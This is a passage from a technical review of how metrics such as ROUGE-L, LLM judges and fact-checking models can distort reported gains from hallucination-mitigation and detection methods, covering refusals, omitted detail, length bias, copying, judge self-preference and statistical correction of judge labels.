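DoLa has the best truthfulness score by a wide margin, but with it the model declines more than half of the questions and gives the fewest true answers. Diver has the worst score, although the model gives the most true answers with it. When the model answers, it is right about 60% of the time with every method. Excluding refusals turns CoCoA's gain of almost six points into a loss of about one point.

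The comparison without refusals is not perfectly fair, since each method leaves different questions unanswered. But a model that refuses mainly when it is unsure should be right more often on the questions it answers. DoLa refused an extra 32% of the questions and gained only two points on the rest, so it seems to have refused almost indiscriminately.

The same paper also reports a gain that isn't due to refusals. With Llama 3, the best version of CoCoA raised truthfulness from 66% to 80%, and from 60.7% to 73.7% when refusals were excluded. Readers could not have distinguished this result from the one for Qwen2.5-14B using a single truthfulness score.

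*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this problem is common. It says that claims of fewer hallucinations often reflect an existing trade-off, in which a model makes fewer errors but is less useful. A developer can get this result with any model by raising the confidence the model needs before it answers.

Similarity metrics do not handle refusals consistently either. TruthfulQA lists "I have no comment" as a true reference for some questions, including one about which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, so that answer gets a perfect ROUGE-L score of 1. For a question about typing a PIN backwards into a cash machine, the true references all say what would or wouldn't happen, and the same refusal scores 0. On datasets whose reference answers are names and dates, a refusal nearly always scores 0. A method that makes a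 model more cautious can therefore gain or lose under ROUGE-L depending on whether the dataset's creators included refusals among the references.

Even within *Listen to the Layers*, the treatment of refusals depends on the dataset. The judge accepts them on TruthfulQA, but its instructions for Natural Questions prohibit evading a question if the supplied passage contains the answer. Both rules are defensible, since a model that has been given the answer has no reason to say it doesn't know. But a more cautious model would score better on TruthfulQA and worse on Natural Questions, even if it behaved the same way on both.

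### Saying less, or saying more

A model can also avoid errors without refusing to answer, by leaving out details it might get wrong. Chang and colleagues asked medical models to write reports on chest X-rays and measured hallucination with CHAIR, the share of findings in the model's report that are absent from the real one. Suppose the real report has four findings. A model that mentions only one of them scores a perfect 0. A model that mentions three and adds one false finding scores 25%, although its report is more complete.

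For this reason, Chang and colleagues also report recall, here the share of real findings that the model mentions.

| Model | Method | CHAIR (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Unmodified | 20.85 | 25.17 |
| LLaVA-Med | M3ID | 20.69 | 22.87 |
| LLaVA-Med | OPERA | 16.39 | 27.55 |
| LLaVA-Med | DAMRO | 19.30 | 31.21 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | Unmodified | 19.74 | 13.27 |
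| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | M3ID | 18.18 | 10.71 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | OPERA | 20.98 | 19.13 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | DAMRO | 18.28 | 14.88 |

All three methods change decoding. M3ID lowers the hallucination rate for both models, but the reports also mention fewer of the real findings. With DAMRO, both models hallucinate less and mention more of the real findings, so the gain can't come from leaving findings out. OPERA improves both measures for one model, but for the other, the reports mention more of the real findings and the hallucination rate rises slightly.

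In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider test of six mitigation methods on three models that describe images, using four benchmarks. Methods that lowered hallucination rates often also made the descriptions less detailed or left out more of the objects in the image. The gains did not reliably carry over to tests of perception and reasoning. A hallucination measure that ignores missing content can therefore make a method appear to work, even if the measure is not a similarity metric.

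Longer answers cause the opposite problem. Many of the methods that Ding and colleagues tested have the model debate, check or rewrite its answer, which tends to produce longer text. ROUGE-L's length bias would then explain why Multi-agent Debate lost 10 points under ROUGE-L but gained three under GPT-judge.

The three versions of Rowen fit this explanation. They write and repair answers in the same way, and differ only in the test for when a repair is needed. Their GPT-judge scores are within about three points of each other, but their ROUGE-L scores range from 22.36 to 31.15. If the full version repairs fewer answers, more of them keep their original short form, which would raise ROUGE-L without making them any truer. Answer lengths for each method would show whether this explanation is correct.

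### Writing like the references

Training can teach a model to write in the style of the reference answers, which raises similarity scores whether or not the content improves. *TrueBrief* allows a comparison between two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce reference summaries. In preference training, it learns to favor a reference summary over a copy to which the researchers added false or unsupported details.

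The next table shows how much each kind of training improved models of four sizes. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Fine-tuning, ROUGE-L | Fine-tuning, faithfulness | Preference training, ROUGE-L | Preference training, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 1.5 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
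| 7 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

Fine-tuning raises ROUGE-L by the same amount at every model size, as we would expect if the models were mainly learning a style. The gain in faithfulness is smaller and varies with size. For the smallest model, fine-tuning scores slightly higher on ROUGE-L than preference training, although preference training improved faithfulness five times as much. A developer who relied on ROUGE-L would choose the wrong kind of training for that model and overestimate how much training helps the largest one.

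An LLM judge also rated the summaries for completeness, relevance, fluency and coherence. Fine-tuning lowered all four ratings for the two smallest models, even though it raised their ROUGE-L and faithfulness scores. Some of these drops were only 0.01 to 0.03 points, where the models' ratings ranged from about 2.5 to 4.5, but coherence fell from 4.30 to 4.02 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Training a model to imitate references can even increase hallucination. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians who did not know which system wrote each text counted 29 hallucinations from the original model and 57 after fine-tuning on instructions written by other clinicians. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented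 medications from 1 to 8. Ratings for fluency and coherence also rose.

The guidelines for the annotators suggest why. Clinicians writing these instructions have sources besides the note, so they can correctly mention a follow-up visit or a drug that the note leaves out. A model trained on their texts learns to include such details, and it makes them up when it has only the note. The paper reports no similarity scores, but a metric that compared outputs with the clinicians' texts might well have scored the more convincing imitation higher.

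A similarity score can fall when a model becomes more faithful. If a reference summary contains a detail that the source doesn't support, a faithful summary leaves it out and matches fewer of the reference's words. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained models to write more factual summaries and found a trade-off between ROUGE-L and factuality, as an earlier study had. Its discussion of the results cites Maynez and colleagues, who found hallucinations in human-written reference summaries.

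Style could also account for CoCoA's higher F1 score on Natural Questions. The judge accepted 89.8% of the unmodified model's answers, but only 48.3% matched a reference exactly, so at least 41 of every 100 answers were accepted despite being worded differently from the reference. CoCoA raised exact matches by 2.9 points, and rewording a small share of those answers to match the references would be enough to produce that gain.

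### Copying the source

A summary can be faithful because it repeats the source. An exact copy of an article's first sentence is fully supported by the article, and it will score high on any metric that compares a summary with its source. It may still be a poor summary, since the first sentence may not contain the main point.

In one example that Subbalakshmi and colleagues give in favor of CoCoA, the source is a short news item about a rugby player who extended his contract with a club it calls "the Tigers". Greedy decoding, DoLa and Diver all replaced the nickname with a club's full name, and the researchers marked all three summaries as wrong. CoCoA's summary kept "the Tigers", and 27 of its 31 words come from a single sentence of the article.

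Copying was a sensible choice here, because the article doesn't give the club's full name and the names in the other summaries were guesses. But the example shows that a method can become more faithful to an article by paraphrasing less, without getting better at interpreting it. One example can't show how much of CoCoA's overall gain comes from copying.

Copying a sentence from the article can raise or lower a summary's ROUGE-L score, depending on how the reference was written. The copied sentence scores well if the reference reuses the article's phrases. If the reference is a free paraphrase, it shares few words with the copied sentence, which then scores badly even though it is faithful to the article. The same change in how much a model copies could therefore look like progress on one summarization dataset and a setback on another.

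### Results that survive a change of metric

In most of the comparisons in the four papers, changing the metric does not change whether the method appears to work. In *TrueBrief*, all 15 comparisons between a trained model and the original have the same direction under ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the faithfulness score. This agreement is a little less impressive because all the training used reference summaries and could be expected to raise similarity in any case. Still, faithfulness did not fall while similarity rose, as might have happened in the clinical study.

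*MEDHEVAL*'s test of medical knowledge is better evidence, because no method in it trains on the references. Two changes to decoding, DoLa and PAI (which increases a model's attention to the image), improve both medical models under all six similarity metrics and in Claude's hallucination ratings. Under both ROUGE-L and Claude's ratings, PAI is the best method for LLaVA-Med and OPERA is the best for LLaVA-Med-1.5.

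VCD on LLaVA-Med is the only method in this test that switches between helpful and harmful depending on the metric. It raises ROUGE-L from 30.44 to 30.61 but worsens the hallucination rating from 1.92 to 1.96. With about 2,300 questions and this much variation in the ratings, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the 0.04 difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. Three of the other reversals involve OPERA on LLaVA-Med, which ranks last of eight on all six similarity metrics but fifth on Claude's ratings.

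Chang and colleagues also checked the ratings against two human annotators and found a correlation of 0.83. But the ratings are not fully independent of the similarity metrics, because Claude saw the same reference answers that the metrics used. GPT-4 wrote those answers from X-ray reports and medical textbooks, and people checked a sample of 50.

*Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for its method, RAD. RAD ranks first under two LLM judges, whose rankings of all the methods on TruthfulQA correlate at about 0.96. Under ROUGE-L and BERTScore, it is among the top two in most tests and never last. According to the paper, these two similarity metrics separate the methods much less clearly than the judges do.

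Comparing methods with a metric is safe when its error rates are the same for every method, which may explain the difference between *MEDHEVAL* and the Rowen experiment. The *MEDHEVAL* methods make small adjustments to how one model chooses its words, so the answers probably stay similar in length and style. In the Rowen experiment, Ding and colleagues compared plain ChatGPT with systems that search the web, hold debates and rewrite their answers. ROUGE-L's error rates are much more likely to differ across such varied answers. With only four papers, this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, flips should be most common when a mitigation method changes how a model writes.

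Whether a method appears to work can also depend on which model judges the answers. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) tested a pipeline that passes each answer through three stages, and had three language models score how well the answers at each stage handled context. On realistic prompts, the score rose by 0.128 between the first and last stages under the original judge, but fell by 0.111 and 0.082 under the other two. On prompts about invented things, the score clearly rose under all three judges, by between 0.200 and 0.378. That gain came entirely from answers that discussed the general topic and said nothing about the invented thing.

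## Are LLM judges and fact-checking models a sound replacement?

An LLM judge avoids the worst faults of a similarity metric. It takes the question into account, so it can accept a correct answer in unexpected words and reject one that matches the reference except for the date. It is also cheap, and in the human comparisons described earlier, judges agreed with annotators more closely than ROUGE or BERTScore did. For faithfulness, researchers can use a fact-checking model, which checks whether a source document supports a claim. These are strong reasons to switch, but judges and fact-checking models make errors too, and those errors can also favor one method over another.

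### How closely current judges match human graders

Much of the evidence on judges comes from GPT-4 and its smaller variants. Newer studies mostly find high agreement between judges and people on short factual answers. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions that ask for a list of facts. Human graders marked 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same label to 92.8% of them. It matched the graders' labels more often than ROUGE with a threshold did.

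In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about details that sources disagree on, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. Their judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with three annotators on 90% to 93% of answers and ranked the models in the same order.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between its judge and people on legal questions, but the judge was too strict. In every 1,000 answers, it rejected 108 that people accepted and accepted only nine that people rejected. Its true-acceptance rate was 85% and its false-acceptance rate was 3%. People rated 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the judge rated 62.1% correct.

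The clearest counterexample is *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that explains policies to students. GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average correctness score of 1.442 on a scale from 0 to 2, while human raters gave them 1.240. The next table compares the four studies. The kappa for the legal questions is calculated from the published counts, and the kappa for the student policies counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

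| What the judge graded | Kappa with human graders | Tendency of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Items in lists of facts | 0.79 | Slightly strict |
| Facts on which sources disagree | 0.82 to 0.88 | Slightly lenient |
| Legal questions | 0.74 | Strict |
| Student policies, correctness | 0.14 | Lenient |

The same chatbot study shows why matching averages are weak evidence of a good judge. GPT-5.4 and the human raters gave almost the same average score for groundedness, meaning support from the retrieved text (1.667 and 1.632), but their kappa was only 0.40. They often disagreed on individual answers, and the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the averages.

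### Fact-checking models with equal accuracy and different errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five evaluators that check claims against source documents: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three smaller open models from the MiniCheck series, including Bespoke-7B. They used 11 datasets of summaries, answers based on retrieved documents and other long answers, in which people had marked whether the source fully supported each claim. They split one dataset into its four parts, which gave 14 subsets in total.

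Godbole and Jia measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B both scored about 77%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia calculated the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both evaluators flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. For example, if each flags 60 claims and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40 out of 80, or 50%. In their results, the overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 subsets and below 65% on nine. A developer who studies the flagged claims to learn how a model fails could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the evaluator.

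Two models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions, one by accepting too many claims and the other by rejecting too many. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B accepted 53% of the supported claims and rejected 67% of the unsupported ones.

Estimates of how often a system hallucinates differed even more. In one set of dialogue summaries, people found unsupported claims in 49.0% of one system's summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19.2% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 78.8%, although both evaluators had a balanced accuracy of about 69% on that dataset. The hallucination rate a paper reports for this system would therefore depend heavily on which evaluator it used.

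### Wrong about significance, rarely about direction

Godbole and Jia also tested whether the evaluators could compare systems. For each pair, they checked whether the difference in error rates was statistically significant under the human labels and under the evaluator's labels. Across eight subsets, GPT-4-turbo gave the wrong result for 26% of pairs on average. They report 20% for Bespoke-7B, although the paper's tables average to about 23%.

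An evaluator was wrong if it found a significant difference that the human labels did not show, or missed one that they did. Neither GPT-4-turbo nor Bespoke-7B reversed a significant difference. According to a footnote, no evaluator did, but one of the paper's tables includes a single reversal by MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

In about a quarter of comparisons, GPT-4-turbo is wrong about whether the difference between two systems is significant. This is less serious than picking the worse system, but it can still put a false claim into a paper. In a count from the tables, GPT-4-turbo found 51 significant differences among 93 pairs, and 14 of them were not significant under the human labels. It also missed ten differences that were significant under the human labels.

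The 26% can't be compared directly with the earlier counts for detectors and mitigation methods, because those included every change of order, however small. Rank correlations allow a closer comparison. On the six subsets where the systems' error rates were not too close together, Kendall's tau with the human ranking averaged 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B. This means that they put about 7 and 15 of 90 pairs in the wrong order, or 8% and 17%. Both are below the 29% found when comparing similarity metrics with other measures in four mitigation papers. But those papers tested different systems and mostly lacked human labels, so this is only a rough indication that fact-checking models are better.

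### Shared words still affect the result

Fact-checking models are still influenced by the words a claim shares with its source, though they do more than count them. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. For example, a claim containing "Dublin office" would share that pair with this invented source: "The company closed its Dublin office and expanded the one in Cork."

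| Claim | Supported? | Word pairs found in the source |
|---|---|---|
| "The company expanded its Dublin office" | No | 3 of 5 |
| "The firm shut its premises in Dublin" | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The evaluators did worst on claims like these. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source.

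This biases tests of mitigation methods. If a method makes a model copy more from its source, a fact-checking model will accept more of the claims, including some that the source doesn't support. It will also reject more supported claims if a method encourages paraphrasing. The bias is weaker than in ROUGE, but it affects the same kind of comparison.

Evaluators that can't process a long document at once split it into pieces and accept a claim only if at least one piece supports it on its own. They can therefore reject a true claim that combines facts from distant paragraphs. Godbole and Jia tested this by making Bespoke-7B check documents in pieces of about 500 words. On long documents in a dataset of Wikipedia claims, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63%.

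Tests on artificial errors can make fact-checking models look much better than they are. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hallucinations and reported an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval's deliberate hallucinations. The same kind of classifier reached only 66% to 69% on two datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations.

### One judge or several

An LLM judge's labels can change with the model, the instructions and chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors by labelling each answer 14 times, with judges from three model families and two versions of the instructions. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04. That gives a 95% range of about ±0.08, and many published gaps between detectors are smaller than 0.08.

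They recommend averaging over several judges and prompts. The detector's scores stay the same, and researchers calculate its AUROC separately with each judge's labels:

Averaged AUROC = (AUROC with judge 1 + … + AUROC with judge K) / K

Averaging four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. This improvement follows from the calculation itself, because the researchers averaged results drawn at random from the 14, and averaging K independent draws always divides the standard deviation by the square root of K. The average becomes more stable, but the calculation can't show whether it is closer to the truth.

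The range of 0.08 also overstates the risk when comparing detectors. If the same judge labels the answers for every detector, an unusually noisy judge lowers all the AUROCs together, so the gap between two detectors varies less than either score does.

Averaging can also reduce the effect of input order on a judge's grades. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a score that averages two gradings, with the reference and the model's answer swapped in the second.

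Averaging LLM judges' results doesn't remove an error that all the judges make. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) separates a judge's error into a random part, which shrinks over repeated runs, and a systematic part, which doesn't. A faulty reference answer causes systematic errors, because every judge that relies on it tends to make the same mistake.

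### When the reference answer is the problem

Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For a question about which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, the reference is "Sutherland", but the accepted variants all refer to the Scottish county of that name. For a question about what kind of animal the margay and the caracal are, the reference is "(Wild) at", probably a damaged copy of "wild cat". A third question is about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", so the correct answer depends on when someone reads it.

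These examples show that disagreement between judges is a good way to find bad references, but they don't show how common bad references are. Feng and colleagues provide an estimate based on 400 answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which annotators fact-checked without seeing the references. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marked as incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those it marked as correct were wrong. A mismatch with a reference was therefore much weaker evidence of error than a match was of truth.

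One proposed grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and checks other answers against facts from Wikipedia. It searches for these facts using only the question, so a wrong answer can't affect the search. A language model then fills in a fixed form about the answer, and a program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1.

The table compares FactForm with other graders on 384 answers. The judges and FactForm all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. A perfect grader would have an AUROC of 1 and zeros in the middle two columns.

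| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score lost by correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.806 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

The two judges are much better than the word-based metrics, but they still deduct too much credit from correct answers. FactForm roughly halves that deduction, but looking up facts accounts for less than half of the improvement, because the same form without any facts already lowers the deduction to 0.115. The result is more convincing than most inventors' tests of their own methods, because Feng and colleagues fixed the criteria and scored every answer before the annotators started.

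FactForm is not always the better choice. It cost about four times as much per answer as a plain judge. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate on answers labeled correct in the dataset. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's average error was no lower than the plain judges'. FactForm also depends on Wikipedia, which can be wrong or incomplete.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether labelling errors change which rule is chosen for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct. They chose the rule with the lowest average squared error. Suppose one rule gives a correct answer a probability of 0.72 and another gives it 1.00. Their squared errors are 0.08 and 0, so the second rule is better. If the answer is wrongly labelled false, the errors become 0.52 and 1, and the first rule looks better. A wrong label affects the comparison only when the two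 rules give different probabilities.

On 141 answers, adjusted probabilities scored better than the model's original confidence under exact-match labels, but worse under human labels. Labels from every LLM judge led to the same choice as the human labels. On 144 answers to new questions, the original confidence again scored best under human labels, but an adjusted rule scored best under labels from the judges that saw only the references. The rules scored close together under human labels, so the wrong choice did little harm. Still, replacing exact match with an LLM judge doesn't always prevent the wrong rule from scoring best.

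### Judges that grade their own relatives

A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to text that it wrote itself. Feng and colleagues list this among the known biases of LLM judges, citing a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng. Researchers can easily introduce this bias by accident, because the most capable models are often both the ones they are testing and the ones they most want to use as judges.

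In the study by Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the questions, graded the answers and was one of the 32 models tested. It scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than the annotators did, the largest excess among the models they checked. This could be chance, but even a small preference can affect a close ranking, and GPT-5.6-Sol finished only 0.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the share of questions for which a model gave every accepted answer. *ListQA* found no such preference in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers from GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, slightly lower than people did.

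Some differences that look like self-preference have another cause. In one subset of *Verify with Caution*, made up of answers to web search questions, human annotators labelled 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's figures were 3.2% and 21.0%, which overstate the Llama model's errors by far more. But Bespoke-7B, which is not an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with 4.3% and 26.2%, so the cause is more likely to be something about how the Llama model writes. Labelling errors can distort a comparison when their rates differ between systems, as they did here.

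Training a model on one judge's verdicts and then testing it with that judge creates the same problem as training a detector on a metric's labels. Testing with an unrelated judge reduces the risk, but human grades are safer because two language models can share a weakness.

### Long and qualified answers

A judge can check a long answer by splitting it into separate facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% accurate on long ones, in a test with 500 facts. Longer answers need not make a judge less accurate on each fact, but errors accumulate if one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right about 94% of facts would label every fact in a ten-fact answer correctly only 54% of the time.

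*Verify with Caution* shows this effect in dialogue summaries. For one system, which made errors in 49.0% of its summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points and the share of faulty summaries by 29.8 points.

LLM judges can misjudge vague, partial or qualified answers, whatever their length. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific. Some of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested could mark an answer as undecided, and 79% to 89% of the answers marked this way were correct. Dropping these answers therefore removes mostly correct ones and makes the model being evaluated look less accurate.

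LLM judges may be least reliable when an answer depends on expert reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. Another language model's grades differed substantially from those of the expert committee. Committee members said the models' text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", so a judge that rewards fluent writing could overrate such answers.

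### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest testing detectors on tasks that need neither a judge nor a reference answer. They use BigCodeBench, where a program tests the code a model writes, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text follows rules about its form, such as including a sentence of exactly 12 words. The same answer then always gets the same label, and the label doesn't depend on how closely the answer resembles a stored one.

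These tasks can also expose weaknesses in judges. On COLLIE, most judges ranked detectors in an order largely unrelated to the ranking from the exact labels. Only the largest judges, with instructions adapted to the task, did better. A text can follow all the rules and mean something completely different from the reference, and most judges did not account for that.

Tasks with exact labels avoid labelling errors, but they don't test knowledge of facts. A model whose code fails has not necessarily made a false claim about the world, and a detector that predicts failing code may be poor at spotting a wrong date. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no detector was best on every type of task. For example, EigenScore and a detector based on the probability of the most likely answer did well on longer code. Adjusting for length hurt most detectors, except when the task was to notice shuffled words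 in a source text.

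## How can one check a result that rests on similarity scores?

Programs can't check the answers to most factual questions, so many results will keep depending on imperfect labels. Readers can spot some likely problems from the paper alone, and researchers who have the models' answers can test for them. With a few hundred human labels, researchers can also see how much these problems change the result.

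### Checks that need only the paper

A reader can start by finding the exact rule that turned scores into labels, including the metric variant, the threshold, the choice of F1 or recall, and any rescaling of BERTScore. If a paper tests on TruthfulQA, it also matters whether the rule uses the false reference answers, as the rule that Lin and colleagues checked does.

The next check is to compare answer lengths before and after mitigation. Extra words lower ROUGE-L F1, so a method that shortens typical answers from 20 words to 8 could seem to help even if the facts stay the same, and one that lengthens them could seem to do harm. If a method makes answers longer and still scores higher, length bias can't explain the gain, and the true gain is probably larger than reported. Papers often leave out answer lengths, but one can estimate them roughly from the prompt and a few sample answers.

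The paper should also report how many questions each system refused and how it counted the refusals. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a system made fewer errors because it was more accurate or because it answered fewer questions.

A second metric is a useful check only if it fails in different ways from the first, so an LLM judge adds much more to a ROUGE result than another version of ROUGE does. Reading the whole table also helps, because a proposed method can stay in first place when the metric changes while much of the order below it shifts, as happened with HaloScope.

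### Checks that need the answers

A researcher who has the saved answers can relabel them without rerunning the models. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library with more than 30 detectors, can label answers by ROUGE, BLEU, exact match or an LLM judge. The judge should not be a model that the detector also uses. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge and detector would then probably share errors, which could inflate the detector's score.

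Varying the threshold also takes little effort. If two methods change order between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, the paper has no clear winner. But an order that holds at every threshold can still be wrong, because a wordier system gets lower ROUGE-L scores whatever the threshold.

We can test directly whether answer length explains a result by comparing only answers of similar length. In the invented example, the detector that only measured length reached an AUROC of 0.83. If we keep only the short answers, its AUROC falls to 0.5, and the useful detector returns to its true 0.70. For mitigation methods, we can keep only the questions that both systems answered at similar length. This discards the answers that the method changed most, so a gain that disappears is a reason for suspicion but not proof of an error.

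Every comparison of detectors should also include answer length as a baseline. If a detector can't beat that baseline under a given label, it may be measuring little more than length.

Finally, the researcher can report the share of method pairs that change order when the metric changes. The researcher also needs to know how many reversals to expect by chance, and can estimate this by resampling the questions many times and counting reversals under the same metric. If changing the metric reverses 5 of 15 pairs and resampling typically reverses 4, chance could explain most of the reversals.

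### Correcting the measured share

People have to label a random sample of answers from each system to estimate how many of the metric's labels are wrong, because the other checks don't show this. Ideally, they do so without seeing the system's name or the metric's label. They should check the facts and not only compare answers with the reference, or mistakes in the reference will carry over into the corrected result.

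The sample gives the metric's true-acceptance rate and false-acceptance rate for that system. A formula then estimates the true share of correct answers:

Corrected share = (measured share − false-acceptance rate) / (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the metric accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

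In the invented example, the mitigation method raised accuracy from 50% to 60% but lowered the share of answers the metric accepts from 50% to 43.2%. If annotators label 200 of the new answers, they might find 120 correct and 80 wrong. If the metric accepts 84 of the correct answers (70%) and about 3% of the wrong ones, the corrected share is (0.432 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or 60%. The same calculation for the baseline, where the metric accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, gives 50%. After correction, the apparent loss of 6.8 points is a gain of 10 points.

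The estimate is uncertain because the measured share and both rates come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that covers all three sources. Let M be the measured share among n automatically labelled answers, p the corrected share, T and F the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates, and c and w the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the human sample:

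Variance = [M(1 − M)/n + p²T(1 − T)/c + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/w] / (T − F)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 1,000 automatically labelled answers and the 200 human labels above, the margin is ±8.9 points, so the true share probably lies between 51% and 69%. About two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the true-acceptance rate, so labelling more answers by hand would narrow the margin much more than labelling more automatically.

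In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, a slightly adjusted version of this interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates. If the rates are 0.95 and 0.05, a one-point error in the measured share shifts the result by 1.1 points. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the same error shifts it by 10 points.

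In real data, the difference between the rates at which a metric accepts correct and incorrect answers can be small. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected human judgments of 1,455 answers from several question-answering systems. People accepted 1,100 of them. With a threshold of 0.5, ROUGE-L accepted 285 of those 1,100 (26%) and 19 of the other 355 (5%). The share of correct answers was therefore 21% by ROUGE-L and 76% by human judgment.

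If a researcher had only 200 human labels and 1,000 ROUGE labels for such data, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about ±29 percentage points, compared with ±6 points using the human labels alone.

So the correction can be worse than not using the metric at all. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a metric that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the two acceptance rates must differ by at least 0.71 before the correction can beat the human labels alone, even with unlimited automatic labels. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the requirement. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

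The formula can also give an impossible negative result, which happens when the measured share is below the false-acceptance rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to pairs taken from peer reviews, sets such results to zero. But zero can be badly wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and flagged no defects in one batch, so the correction could not raise the count above zero, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

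### Why each system needs its own sample

Labelling one sample and applying the metric's error rates from it to every system would save money. This is safe only if those rates are the same for every system, which is often in doubt.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

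| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Applying the same correction to both models made a wrong result much worse, and the interval still excluded zero. The judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers differed by 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

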